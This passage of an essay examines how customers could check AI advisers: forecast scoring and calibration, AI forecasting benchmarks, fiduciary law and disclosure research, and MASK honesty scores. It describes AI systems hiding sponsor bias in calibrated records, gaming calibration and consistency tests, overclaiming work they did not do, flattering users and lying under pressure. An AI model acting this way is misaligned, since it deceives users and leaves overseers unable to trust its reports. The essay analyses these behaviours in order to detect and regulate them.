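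Small exaggerations, however, barely change the expected Brier score. Reporting 70% when you believe 60% raises it by only 0.01. If the fund cut its payment for each forecast by $100 times the score, this exaggeration would cost the adviser $1 on average, less than the $2 sponsor's fee in the earlier example. The fund would have to deduct more than $200 times the score for the adviser to earn more by being honest. Most customers pay a subscription and deduct nothing for inaccurate forecasts.

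The average Brier score is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score, which measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of a place where it rains every second day. One forecaster says 100% on the rainy days and 0% on the dry days, and another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0 and the second 0.25.

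Calibration still has some value for a customer making decisions. Someone who acts on calibrated forecasts could not have done better, over the whole record, by treating every 80% as 70%. Foster and Hart's 2026 paper proves a general version of this for any decision where the possible gains and losses are limited. The 50% rain forecaster's advice is useless, though it isn't bad in this sense.

### How many forecasts a customer needs

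Consider an adviser whose "80%" events happen 70% of the time. To tell this adviser from a calibrated one, a customer needs about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.8\times0.2}+0.84\sqrt{0.7\times0.3}}{0.8-0.7}\right)^2\approx137$$

forecasts with known outcomes. The 1.96 limits the chance of wrongly accusing a calibrated adviser to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching the one who exaggerates. If the events happened only 60% of the time, 36 forecasts would be enough. If they happened 75% of the time, she would need about 530.

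An analyst who receives one 80% forecast a month needs more than eleven years to collect 137, and the developer will have replaced the model many times by then. If she takes ten minutes to record each forecast and look up its result, checking them also costs her nearly $1,400 at $60 an hour. A platform with 10,000 customers like her issues 137 such forecasts in less than half a day. It still has to wait for the outcomes, but the work costs about 14 cents per customer.

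Adding forecasts helps less when they tend to fail together. For example, a jump in fuel prices would cut most freight companies' margins at once. If the outcomes have a correlation of only 0.1 with one another, a million forecasts provide no more information about calibration than ten independent ones would. The platform therefore needs forecasts on many subjects over several years.

Forecasts about AI itself can be hard to judge even after the outcomes are known. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 essay *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts see this as a single correlated failure and expect it to correct itself. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from historical frequencies, does not suit the subject. Because the outcomes are linked, a few years of them cannot show which group is right.

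### Passing the test without knowing anything

A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can also build a calibrated record. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature, which picks the weather. Nature can defeat any fixed forecasting rule by making it rain whenever the rule gives less than a 50% chance and keeping it dry otherwise, so that every day with a 40% forecast turns out wet. But a forecaster who chooses partly at random can bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies, whatever Nature does.

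Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, sketch a proof that a forecaster can be approximately calibrated using only past weather. Suppose first that Nature has to announce its plan, including the chance of rain each day given the days before. Whatever the plan, the forecaster can round that chance to, say, the nearest 1% and end up calibrated to within the rounding. The minimax theorem, which covers games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, then implies that the order of moves does not matter if both sides can randomise. Some random strategy must therefore do about as well without the announcement.

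The problem extends beyond calibration tests. The survey describes a result by Alvaro Sandroni that applies to any test decided after a fixed number of forecasts. If the test nearly always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, whatever they are, then someone who knows nothing about them can nearly always pass it too. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random mixture of known ones.

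These results apply to a forecaster with unlimited skill at gaming tests. Lance Fortnow and Vohra found a fast test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers efficiently, which is widely thought to be infeasible. Colin Stewart shows that effective tests generally exist if the tester has prior beliefs about how the world works and accepts a small chance, judged by those beliefs, of failing a true expert. A customer can accept that chance more easily than a mathematician who wants a guarantee.

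A developer can hide a bias in a calibrated record without any of this theory. Suppose half of a system's 80% forecasts favour sponsors' products and come true 70% of the time, while the other half come true 90% of the time. Overall, 80% come true, so the record looks perfectly calibrated even though every forecast is ten points off. The average Brier score is 0.16, against 0.15 for honest forecasts. Anyone who splits the record by sponsor can find the bias after a few hundred forecasts, but customers don't know who the sponsors are.

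Comparing rivals works better than testing one forecaster alone. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, prove that a simple test can always identify which of two experts knows the true probabilities, within a fixed number of forecasts. Foster and Vohra, in their survey, interpret it as a likelihood ratio test. For each event, the tester divides the probability one expert gave to what happened by the probability the other gave, then multiplies these ratios together. If one expert gives each of ten events a 90% chance, the other gives each 50%, and nine of them happen, the result is about 40 to 1 in favour of the first.

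The comparison requires one of the experts to know the truth. According to the survey, Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni showed that if neither does, both can pass with false forecasts. This is a concern with AI systems because developers train them on much of the same text. If two systems shared a mistaken view of freight prices, comparing them would not alert the analyst.

### What reputation does to a forecast

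Customers who can't score forecasts properly still form opinions of forecasters, and these opinions can distort the forecasts. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) analyse economists who want a reputation for good information.

Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%, and one economist's private research points to 6%. If she trusts both equally, her honest forecast is 4%. Clients who assume she is honest will work out that her research pointed to 6%, which will look two points off if growth is 4%, as she expects. If she forecasts 3% instead, they will conclude that her research pointed to 4%, the growth she expects. Concern for her reputation therefore moves her forecast towards what everyone already thought.

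Clients who understand this won't take her forecasts at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that they then can't convey everything she knows in any equilibrium. Clients might, for instance, believe her only about whether growth will be above or below average. The forecasts are no longer biased, but they contain less information.

A contest with one prize pushes forecasts the other way. With many competitors, a forecaster near the consensus shares the prize if she is right, so she gains by moving away from it. With the same numbers, she would forecast about 4.5%. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies in which professional forecasts erred in the direction this theory predicts. Both distortions disappear if the forecaster's reward depends only on the size of her own error.

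AI developers face both incentives. A developer that wants to top a leaderboard gains from bold forecasts, while one that fears headlines about a failed prediction may prefer a model that stays close to the conventional view. Contest rules can reduce the incentive to be bold, though most of the publicity still goes to the winner. The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, divides its prize money in proportion to points, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

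### AI forecasters in 2026

In February 2026 Metaculus (2026), the platform that runs the Cup, introduced FutureEval, which gives major AI models the same prompt and scores their forecasts. Professional human forecasters were still ahead, and Metaculus projected that AI might pass them by mid-2027.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, initially estimated that superforecasters were ahead by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress, and projected parity for November 2026.

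In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from the start-up Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events.

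"Statistically indistinguishable" means that the data could not rule out equal skill, which also happens when there are too few questions to detect a difference. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer AI forecasts on different questions. It acknowledges that this method grows less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

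Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, makes the same objection more sharply in *Not So Fast*. Its earlier article, *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), reported that in April superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the nearest AI scored 75.8, on a scale where higher is better. The company has a financial interest in the answer, but the institute concedes the point about old data.

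Another weakness of market questions is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August scored worse than that price. None beat it after allowing for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. A customer could have copied the price for free. This comparison limits what the best scores prove about judgment, but it is less informative about the questions customers usually ask, which have no market.

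On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen wrote Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) before the final result. It describes such tournaments as closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests. Even so, AI systems are now at least competitive with very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within months.

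Some buyers can check this. Hedge funds buy AI forecasts faster than anyone else, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. A fund that places hundreds of bets learns fairly soon whether the forecasts make money, so it has the record that the analyst lacks. FutureSearch, another forecasting start-up, had gained 6% since June on $100,000 it bet through its own AI. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but that was among the best returns in the betting platform's history, and with so many customers, a few will do extremely well by luck.

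Developers can also avoid waiting for outcomes. The Hindustan Times article describes start-ups that give a system only the data available before a past event, compare its forecast with what happened, and adjust the system. This makes forecasts much easier to train on, as long as the system hasn't already seen the answer. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) claims results indistinguishable from superforecasters' on past questions like these. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of these claims, rates that report as the most careful but concludes that nobody had yet ruled out leaked answers or statistical noise as explanations.

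### Everyday confidence

Contest results are weak evidence about how reliable the stated confidence of an ordinary assistant is, such as the one that wrote the investment memo. Most of the leading entries are specialised systems that search for data and combine several models. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the models behind ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind those systems. Contests also ask for percentages on questions with an agreed way to settle them, whereas assistants mostly use words such as "likely" or "I'm confident", which can't be scored until someone decides what percentage they stand for.

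The available evidence points towards overconfidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* found that models overestimate their chance of being correct, and the K-Bench judges often tagged models' reports for overclaiming. *Tetlock Among the Machines* states that even specialised forecasting agents are sometimes too confident in their reasoning. None of this evidence directly measures calibration in ordinary conversations.

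A developer could check the accuracy of its model's stated confidence on factual questions without delay. It could ask the model 10,000 questions with known answers, request a confidence percentage with each answer, and see how often the 80% answers are right. A customer who asks a few questions a day on different subjects has no answer key. Even a good result on the developer's test would not show whether the model's 80% is reliable when it predicts profit margins.

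### Checking forecasts before the outcome

Some forecasting mistakes can be found long before the outcome is known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) test whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent. Two of their ten rules are that the chances of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and that the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B if A happens should equal the chance of both.

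Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance each of winning the same presidential election. A model that bet on these numbers would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the Democrats win, and another 60 cents for a Republican ticket. A trader could sell it both tickets for $1.20 and never pay out more than $1. Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by the profit that such a trader could guarantee.

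OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the test of opposites on 58% of questions taken from forecasting sites. A pair of answers counted as a failure if it was at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. Models have probably improved since, and *Tetlock Among the Machines* reports that forecasting agents now understand that probabilities add up to 100%.

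Inconsistent models also tended to be less accurate, but this depended on the rule. For the rule about A and B, the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score was 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the rule about opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Better models tend to do better at everything, which explains part of the link. Errors on a general knowledge test also predicted the Brier score, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38, though less strongly than inconsistency on the rule about A and B.

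The analyst could try a version of this herself by asking, in a new conversation, for the chance that the freight company's margin will not rise. If the answer is 45%, it contradicts the memo's 70%, and she will know within a minute that at least one of the numbers is wrong, though not which one.

A model can also easily pass the checks without forecasting well. One that answers 50% to everything passes the test of opposites. It fails the rule about A and B, since 50% of 50% is 25%, but a model could learn to pass that too. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to fit one rule, the forecasts became more consistent under that rule, but not reliably under others, and not reliably more accurate. The checks also miss a bias that is applied evenly. A system that gives a sponsor's product an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure is consistent even if the real chance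 of success is 70%.

The checks are most useful when the outcomes aren't yet known. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 of them from 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028, and could apply them to a model immediately.

### Forecasts nobody can score properly

The Brier score rewards honesty only if the forecast doesn't change the outcome, and Ottaviani and Sørensen's main model makes the same assumption. Suppose the customers of a small bank ask a popular assistant how likely the bank is to fail, and move their money according to the answer. If the assistant answers r, the chance of failure becomes 0.1 + 0.8r, so it is 10% after a forecast of 0% and 90% after a forecast of 100%. The only forecast that matches the chance it creates is 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Forecasts of 0% and 100% both score 0.10 on average, so the assistant scores better with an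 extreme answer, and equally well whether that answer makes the bank likely to survive or likely to fail.

Other forecasts are conditional on a choice that the customer never makes. The founder of the meal-kit business might ask whether she would keep half her customers if she raised her price from $20 to $26. If the system gives her a 20% chance and she leaves the price alone, the forecast is never tested. An adviser trying to steer people away from an option can therefore safely understate its prospects, because the more people it deters, the fewer outcomes there are to check the forecast against. Overstating the prospects of a favoured option is riskier, since some customers will try it.

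Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones, and that experts still rank them below the top superforecasters. Even a conditional forecast that comes due may not help the founder. Businesses that raise prices may be those with loyal customers, so their success wouldn't show what a higher price would do to hers. To separate cause from coincidence, the institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, which the founder can't do with her business.

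Some questions take decades to settle. If an assistant tells a 35-year-old that her savings have a 90% chance of lasting through retirement, she will learn whether it was right long after the company has stopped selling that model, so the risk of losing her as a customer gives the company almost no reason to be careful. Researchers face the same delay. Astral Codex Ten identifies one study of 25-year forecasts, all made by people. It suggests that the ideal experiment would ask an AI with no knowledge of modern events to forecast them. Researchers could check those forecasts immediately, but the forecasts would all cover the same stretch of history, where one war or depression could make hundreds of them wrong together.

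## Duties of loyalty and disclosure for human advisers, and for AI

The 35-year-old who asks an assistant whether her savings will last could ask a human financial adviser instead. His answer would be no easier to check, and he may retire long before she finds out whether he was right. Clients of doctors, lawyers and trustees have always had this problem. The law deals with it mainly by regulating advisers' interests and working methods, so that nobody has to prove a particular piece of advice was bad.

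A fiduciary is someone who takes on a position of trust on another person's behalf. The table shows what a fiduciary's main duties would mean for the investment memo if the company selling the AI system owed them to the fund.

| Duty | What it demands | A breach in the memo | What could prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Put the client's interests before your own | The freight company secretly pays the seller for "buy" recommendations | The payment contract |
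| Care | Do competent and diligent work | The system opens three of the twelve filings | A log of its actions |
| Disclosure | Tell the client about conflicts of interest | The memo leaves out the payment | The contract and the memo |

A court could rule on any of these without deciding whether the shares were worth buying.

### A newsletter that traded ahead of its readers

The leading American case on investment advice is the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc.* (1963). The company published a monthly newsletter for about 5,000 subscribers, who paid $18 a year. On six occasions in 1960, it bought shares, recommended them to its readers as a long-term investment, and sold its shares at a profit after the recommendation pushed up the price. It did not tell readers about these trades.

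The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, asked the courts to order the company to disclose such trades. Two lower courts refused. The appeals court, which voted five to four, noted that the SEC had not shown any false figures, unsound advice or recommendations that the publisher did not believe. No one had proved that the shares were poor long-term investments.

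The Supreme Court reversed the decision, holding that under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 the SEC did not have to prove that the publisher meant to harm its clients or that any client had lost money. An adviser who plans to sell within days has a reason to pick shares that will jump when he recommends them, whether or not they will do well over ten years, and he may act on that reason without noticing. Before the Act, advisers had told the SEC that unconscious bias was the larger problem. The court also cited a 1909 New York case in which an adviser who had secretly taken money to promote a share argued that he honestly believed in it, and the judges called his belief "wholly immaterial".

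The opinion quotes an older decision on why courts don't wait for proof of harm. If an agent with a conflict of interest did something improper, "it probably would be hidden and would not appear." This reasoning is close to premise 3, applied to people.

This approach changes when honesty is profitable. In the earlier example, a seller gained $2 from each recommendation that favoured a sponsor, one customer in 500 found out, and one in a hundred of those could prove her case. Damages alone would have to reach $100,000 per case to cancel out the gain. Suppose instead that the undisclosed contract is itself illegal, the seller has made a million such recommendations, and a regulator has a 10% chance of finding the contract. A single penalty of more than $20 million would then outweigh the gain on average.

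The ruling has limits. The SEC sought only disclosure, and the court distinguished this from a suit for damages, in which the common law traditionally required proof of intent and injury when neither side owed the other a special duty. The court also held in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) that genuine newsletters giving every reader the same impersonal advice fall outside the Act. An assistant that asks about a user's age, savings and plans before answering looks more like a personal adviser than a newsletter.

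Brokers, who buy and sell investments for customers, were also long outside the Act. Lawmakers saw them as order-takers, but they gradually became advisers too. Until 2020 a broker's recommendation generally only had to be "suitable" for the customer, so a broker could choose the suitable product with the highest commission. Since June 2020 the SEC's Regulation Best Interest has required brokers to act in an ordinary customer's best interest when making recommendations, without putting their own interest first. Brokerage firms must also abolish sales contests and bonuses for selling particular investments within a limited period, whatever advice these would have produced, but ordinary commissions are still allowed.

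### Does the duty improve the advice?

Conflicts of interest seem to affect financial advice. *The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, 2012) describes a study in which trained people posed as clients with different portfolios. Some portfolios reflected mistakes that benefit advisers, such as chasing funds with high recent returns, while others were well diversified and had very low fees. Advisers often reinforced the mistakes that benefited them, and they recommended funds with higher fees even to clients with diversified, low-fee portfolios. A single client would have heard only a plausible opinion, but the researchers could see the pattern because they had chosen the portfolios and sent clients to many advisers.

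Variable annuities, retirement products whose value depends on a set of investment funds, offer evidence on what a fiduciary duty changes. Insurers usually pay brokers more for selling the expensive ones. In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, Egan, Ge and Tang (2022) estimate that sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'.

In April 2015 the US Department of Labor proposed a fiduciary standard for brokers handling retirement accounts. InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities* reports that sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52% between the first quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016. Sales of all variable annuities fell by 19%, from $32 billion to $26 billion. The department did not issue the final rule until April 2016, and a federal appeals court struck it down in 2018, so the industry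 reacted to a rule that never fully took effect. Some of the fall may have had other causes, but a general decline in demand would not obviously reduce sales of expensive products so much more than sales of cheap ones.

Courts in some American states have ruled that brokers are fiduciaries, and courts in others have not. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2019) compares one large company's annuity sales from 2013 to 2015 in counties on either side of the borders between such states. To allow for other differences between the states, it uses advisers who are registered both as brokers and as investment advisers. These advisers owe a federal fiduciary duty everywhere, so a difference in their sales across a border must come from something other than the state court rulings.

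Brokers with a fiduciary duty sold products whose risk-adjusted returns were 0.25 percentage points higher than those sold by other brokers. On $100,000, that is $250 in the first year. Over 20 years, the difference between earning 5.25% and 5% is about $12,900. A buyer can't see this loss in her own statements, because she doesn't know what a broker with a fiduciary duty would have sold her.

Clients' choices probably don't explain the improvement. SEC studies suggest that clients often can't tell which kind of adviser they have, and many assume that all advisers are fiduciaries. Bhattacharya and colleagues explain that a client can complain or sue without knowing in advance what duty her adviser owed, and a complaint costs the adviser money even if it fails. A legal duty can therefore improve advice that clients can't judge, if enough of them complain for any reason.

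The duty also had a drawback, since there were 16% fewer brokerage firms where it applied. But the researchers found signs of better advice than before, which suggests that firms also changed what they recommended. Opponents of fiduciary rules argue that the rules only make it more expensive to run a firm, whatever the quality of its advice. That effect alone would drive out some firms and shrink the range of advice on offer, but it would not explain the improvement. The researchers estimate that fixed costs caused most of the exits. Firms that faced only a penalty for bad advice would usually find it more profitable to improve the advice than to close.

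The study's simulations suggest that a stricter duty would improve advice further and drive out more firms. Even in the worst case simulated, in which only fixed costs rise, the result was better than if regulators barred the firms known for poor advice, since a ban would not change how the remaining firms behave. The study covers only one company's products, and its measure of quality depends on a model of each contract's value, which an ordinary buyer could not calculate.

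### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure is the easiest of the three duties to impose, and the order in the newsletter case required nothing more. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested how it affects advice. Some participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, and they earned more for accurate estimates. Advisers who could study the jar closely suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was too high. Some of the estimators whose advisers gained from high estimates learned of the conflict of interest.

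*The Unintended Consequences of Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Loewenstein, Sah and Cain, 2012) summarises this experiment and a later one about house prices. Advisers with a conflict gave higher figures than those without one, and substantially higher figures still when the conflict was disclosed. The people they advised discounted the advice more after disclosure, but not enough, so they ended up with less money than if they had not been told about the conflict, and the advisers ended up with more.

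Disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest can make the estimate of the person being advised less accurate. Suppose she is guessing how much money is in a jar that holds $20. When the conflict is hidden, the adviser suggests $24, and she subtracts $2 out of ordinary caution and guesses $22. When the conflict is disclosed, the adviser suggests $28, and she subtracts $4 and guesses $24. Her error doubles from $2 to $4 even though she discounts the advice by twice as much.

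The researchers suggest that advisers exaggerate more because they raise their advice to offset the discount they expect people to apply, and because they feel freer to serve themselves once people have been warned. Estimators find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. In a test Cain describes, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and then guessed the year Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. The irrelevant sum strongly influenced their guesses.

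If a doctor mentions that she receives a fee for each patient who joins a clinical trial, a patient may worry that refusing will look like calling the doctor corrupt. Loewenstein and colleagues report that in experiments and in studies with imagined consultations, disclosure lowered trust in the advice but increased the pressure to follow it. People also readily believe that doctors in general are biased, but not that their own doctor is.

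*Keeping a Clean Reputation* reviews the mixed results of American laws that require publication of drug companies' payments to doctors. After a disclosure law in Massachusetts, prescriptions for both branded and generic drugs fell in several drug classes, so it isn't clear that patients got better treatment. A federal law had little effect on the average payment, and the money went to fewer doctors in larger amounts. Another study found that in states with public disclosure, doctors who had accepted less than $100 got less and those who had accepted more than $100 got more. Publicity may have deterred doctors who took small payments while leaving the strongest conflicts of interest in place.

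Loewenstein and colleagues call disclosure almost certainly a good thing, and they argue that it usually works by changing the behaviour of the person who has to disclose. For example, food-borne illness fell in Los Angeles after public inspectors began grading restaurants for hygiene. A later article by Sah and Loewenstein, *Nothing to Declare*, reports that disclosure, whether required or voluntary, leads advisers to avoid conflicts of interest. Advisers in the coin experiment couldn't do this because the researchers assigned the conflicts. Disclosure should therefore help most when advisers can easily give up the payment, and least when the payment is the core of their business.

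As far as anyone knows, an AI system has no conscience that a warning could ease, but it could still learn to exaggerate more after disclosure. If a developer trains a model on sales, and customers are more sceptical of claims that follow a "Sponsored" label, training will favour pitches strong enough to overcome their scepticism. Labels already did little to protect readers in the sponsored book experiment. On the other hand, few users will worry about insulting an assistant by turning down its suggestion. The remedy medical researchers favour, a second opinion from someone without the conflict, is also much easier to get. The traveller choosing between the Grand and the Linden can ask another company's assistant the same question in a minute, though the two may share some biases from similar training.

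### Information fiduciaries and loyal AI

Several legal scholars have proposed extending fiduciary duties to technology companies. In the best-known proposal, Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that companies such as Google and Facebook resemble doctors and lawyers in some respects. They know a great deal about their users, who know little about them. They invite trust, and users cannot easily check what they do with it. Balkin called such companies "information fiduciaries" and argued that they should owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though lighter ones than a doctor's. A company could still sell advertising, but could not win people's trust and then use what it learned to manipulate them.

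Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and David Pozen replied in 2019 that the comparison fails. A doctor's income does not normally depend on working against the patient, but a platform that sells advertising earns more when it extracts more attention and data. The directors of most large American companies also owe a fiduciary duty to shareholders, and Khan and Pozen doubted that they could serve users loyally as well. They also worried that a vague duty would replace stronger measures, such as limits on the business model or antitrust action. Balkin answered that directors must obey the law even when it costs shareholders money, so a legal duty to users would come first.

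The objection about business models applies to some AI companies more than others. A company that earns its money from subscriptions is in much the same position as an adviser who charges clients directly, the arrangement that American investment advisers' own code recommended before the 1940 Act. A company that sells advertising next to its answers is closer to the platforms Khan and Pozen had in mind.

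Other proposals concern the AI system itself. In 2020 Anthony Aguirre and colleagues argued for "AI loyalty", meaning that designers should build systems to serve the user's interests and make any conflicts of interest plain. In 2023 Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman proposed a procedure in which designers identify whom a system serves and what is in those people's best interests, then build the system to serve those interests loyally and carefully. Under such a standard, the founder with the meal-kit business could object to the reply that praised her brand and played down her losses, because a fiduciary must act in her best interests even when that means telling her something she did not hope to hear. The standard is difficult to apply because someone has to define best interests in advance, in enough detail to train or test a system, for millions of users who want different things.

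### Rules on AI advice

An SEC proposal of July 2023 is the closest the United States has come to a duty of loyalty for AI advice. It covered brokers and investment advisers who use predictive analytics, including AI, in their dealings with investors. Firms would have had to look for conflicts of interest in the technology and eliminate or neutralise, not just disclose, any that put the firm's interest ahead of the investor's. Financial firms objected that the definition of the technology was broad enough to cover ordinary spreadsheets, and that the SEC was abandoning its traditional reliance on disclosure. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

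The older duties of loyalty and disclosure still apply to firms that use AI. An investment adviser who passes on a model's recommendation is as responsible for it as for his own advice. A fund that uses AI probably owes its investors a fiduciary duty, but the company that trained the model and sold it to the fund does not owe the fund such a duty merely because it sold the software.

American lawmakers have done more about chatbots that pose as professionals. A California law in force since January 2026 bars AI systems from using titles or phrases that imply a licensed health professional is giving the advice. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000, although licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work. The GUARD Act, introduced in the US Senate in October 2025, would prohibit chatbots from claiming to be licensed professionals of any kind.

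These measures deal with claims to hold a licence, which are easy to check. A user who knows she is talking to a machine still cannot tell whether its advice is good. The FTC went a little further when it alleged that DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", had never tested whether the service matched a human lawyer. In a settlement finalised in early 2025, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence.

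Under a 2025 Utah law, a mental health chatbot may not promote a product in conversation unless it clearly labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship or business agreement behind it. The company also may not use a person's messages to the chatbot to choose or tailor the advertisements that person sees. This second restriction resembles a duty of loyalty because it removes a temptation rather than requiring the company to disclose it. In the European Union, traders must disclose payments for a higher place in online search results, but it is less certain how far that rule applies to an AI assistant's written answers, where payment might change how a product is described without changing its position.

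### How far an AI resembles a human adviser

A human adviser who cheats clients can lose his licence and livelihood, while an AI model has neither. A regulator could order a company to withdraw a model, but the company would replace it, possibly with one that has the same fault. This difference matters less than it seems to, because much of the pressure on human advisers already comes from their employers. In the annuity market, firms choose the training, insurance and supplier agreements, and regulators can fine them whether their advisers are people or programs.

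The fixed costs of a fiduciary duty drove some brokerage firms out of business, but a large AI developer can spread the same costs over far more clients. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a company with 10 million customers pays $1 per customer, while a start-up with 10,000 customers pays $1,000. The duty would therefore be a light burden for the largest developers but could shut out smaller rivals, who might be the ones willing to compete on honesty.

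A model that serves millions of people also creates conflicts of interest that few human advisers face. The newsletter had only 5,000 subscribers and still moved share prices. If a popular assistant recommended the freight company to everyone who asked about transport shares, it might move the price much more, and anyone who knew its answers in advance could trade ahead of its users. The assistant may also advise both sides of a deal. For example, a couple selling a house and a couple bidding for it can both ask it how hard to bargain. A lawyer would normally have to turn one of the couples away. The model can keep the conversations separate, but neither couple can confirm that it treats them equally.

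The strongest reason to think that fiduciary rules could work better for AI is that its incentives leave records. The Supreme Court considered an adviser's motives too complex for judges to untangle, and it could not test what the newsletter would have recommended if its owner had held no shares. An inspector with an AI system's instructions and sponsor contracts could compare its recommendations with and without the sponsorship, which the traveller could not do. A difference would be direct evidence of disloyalty, and nobody would have to determine what the model intended.

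That test requires a version of the system without the conflict. If the conflict comes from a sponsor's instruction, the inspector can make one by deleting a few lines. If it is flattery learned in training, the only proper comparison is a second model trained without the reward for users' approval, which probably only the developer has. Fiduciary law has never treated an adviser's wish to be liked as a conflict of interest. A financial adviser who tells clients what they want to hear so that they will renew may be giving careless advice, but he has no contract to disclose.

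## Testers, auditors and guarantors who check for the buyer

An inspector can compare an assistant's recommendations with and without a sponsor's contract, which no single customer can do. This suggests an objection to the whole argument, because customers don't need to check an AI's statements if someone else checks them and publishes the result.

A tester can measure how often a model makes false claims like the memo's "I checked all twelve filings". The tester could set up 1,000 similar tasks and make two of the twelve filings impossible to open in each. If one model still reports checking all twelve in 300 tasks and a rival does so in 40, an analyst can choose the rival without ever looking at a log, though she still can't check the claim in her own memo. At $5 a task, the test costs $5,000 per model, or five cents for each of 100,000 customers.

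### What MASK measures

The tester in this example knows the truth because she arranged it. She couldn't do the same with what a model represents as true, so MASK, the benchmark described earlier, infers this from the model's neutral answers. To test the proposition that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%), the tester asks the model the same neutral question three times, plus two related questions. Another language model then records the position taken in each reply, and a program compares the neutral answers with the reply given under pressure.

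Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels agreed with the automatic method's in 86.4% of cases. After each of GPT-4o's replies, they also removed the pressure and asked it whether it had lied. Its answers matched their labels 83.6% of the time. Simply adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty scores of two small Llama models by 12.2% and 8.8%, though both still lied often.

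Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public ranking, uses 500 private questions so that developers can't train on them. Scores run from 42.4 to 96.3. Anthropic and xAI also run the test on their own models. The Anthropic figures below come from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the company's April 2026 report. The others come from the ranking and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. xAI publishes the share of lies, so the table shows 100 minus that share.

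| Model | Who ran the test | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | The benchmark's makers | 49.1 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | The benchmark's makers | 56.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The benchmark's makers | 72.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | The benchmark's makers | 95.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Its developer | 90.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Its developer | 95.4 |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | Its developer | 51 |
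| Grok 4.5 | Its developer, with its own grading | 99.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | Its developer, with its own grading | 98.1 |

The rise among Claude models supports the objection, since a published rate gives developers something to improve and compete on. But the scores can overstate honesty, because a model that dodges the question counts as not lying. According to Scale Labs, about 25% to 35% of replies are evasive or come from models with no consistent belief. A score of 95 could therefore mean 65 honest answers, 30 evasions and 5 lies out of 100 replies.

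xAI changed its grading so that a reply no longer counts as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. The change is defensible because playing a role isn't lying, but outsiders can't tell how much of the gap between Grok 4.1's and Grok 4.5's results comes from the model and how much from the new grading.

### How rare an audit can be

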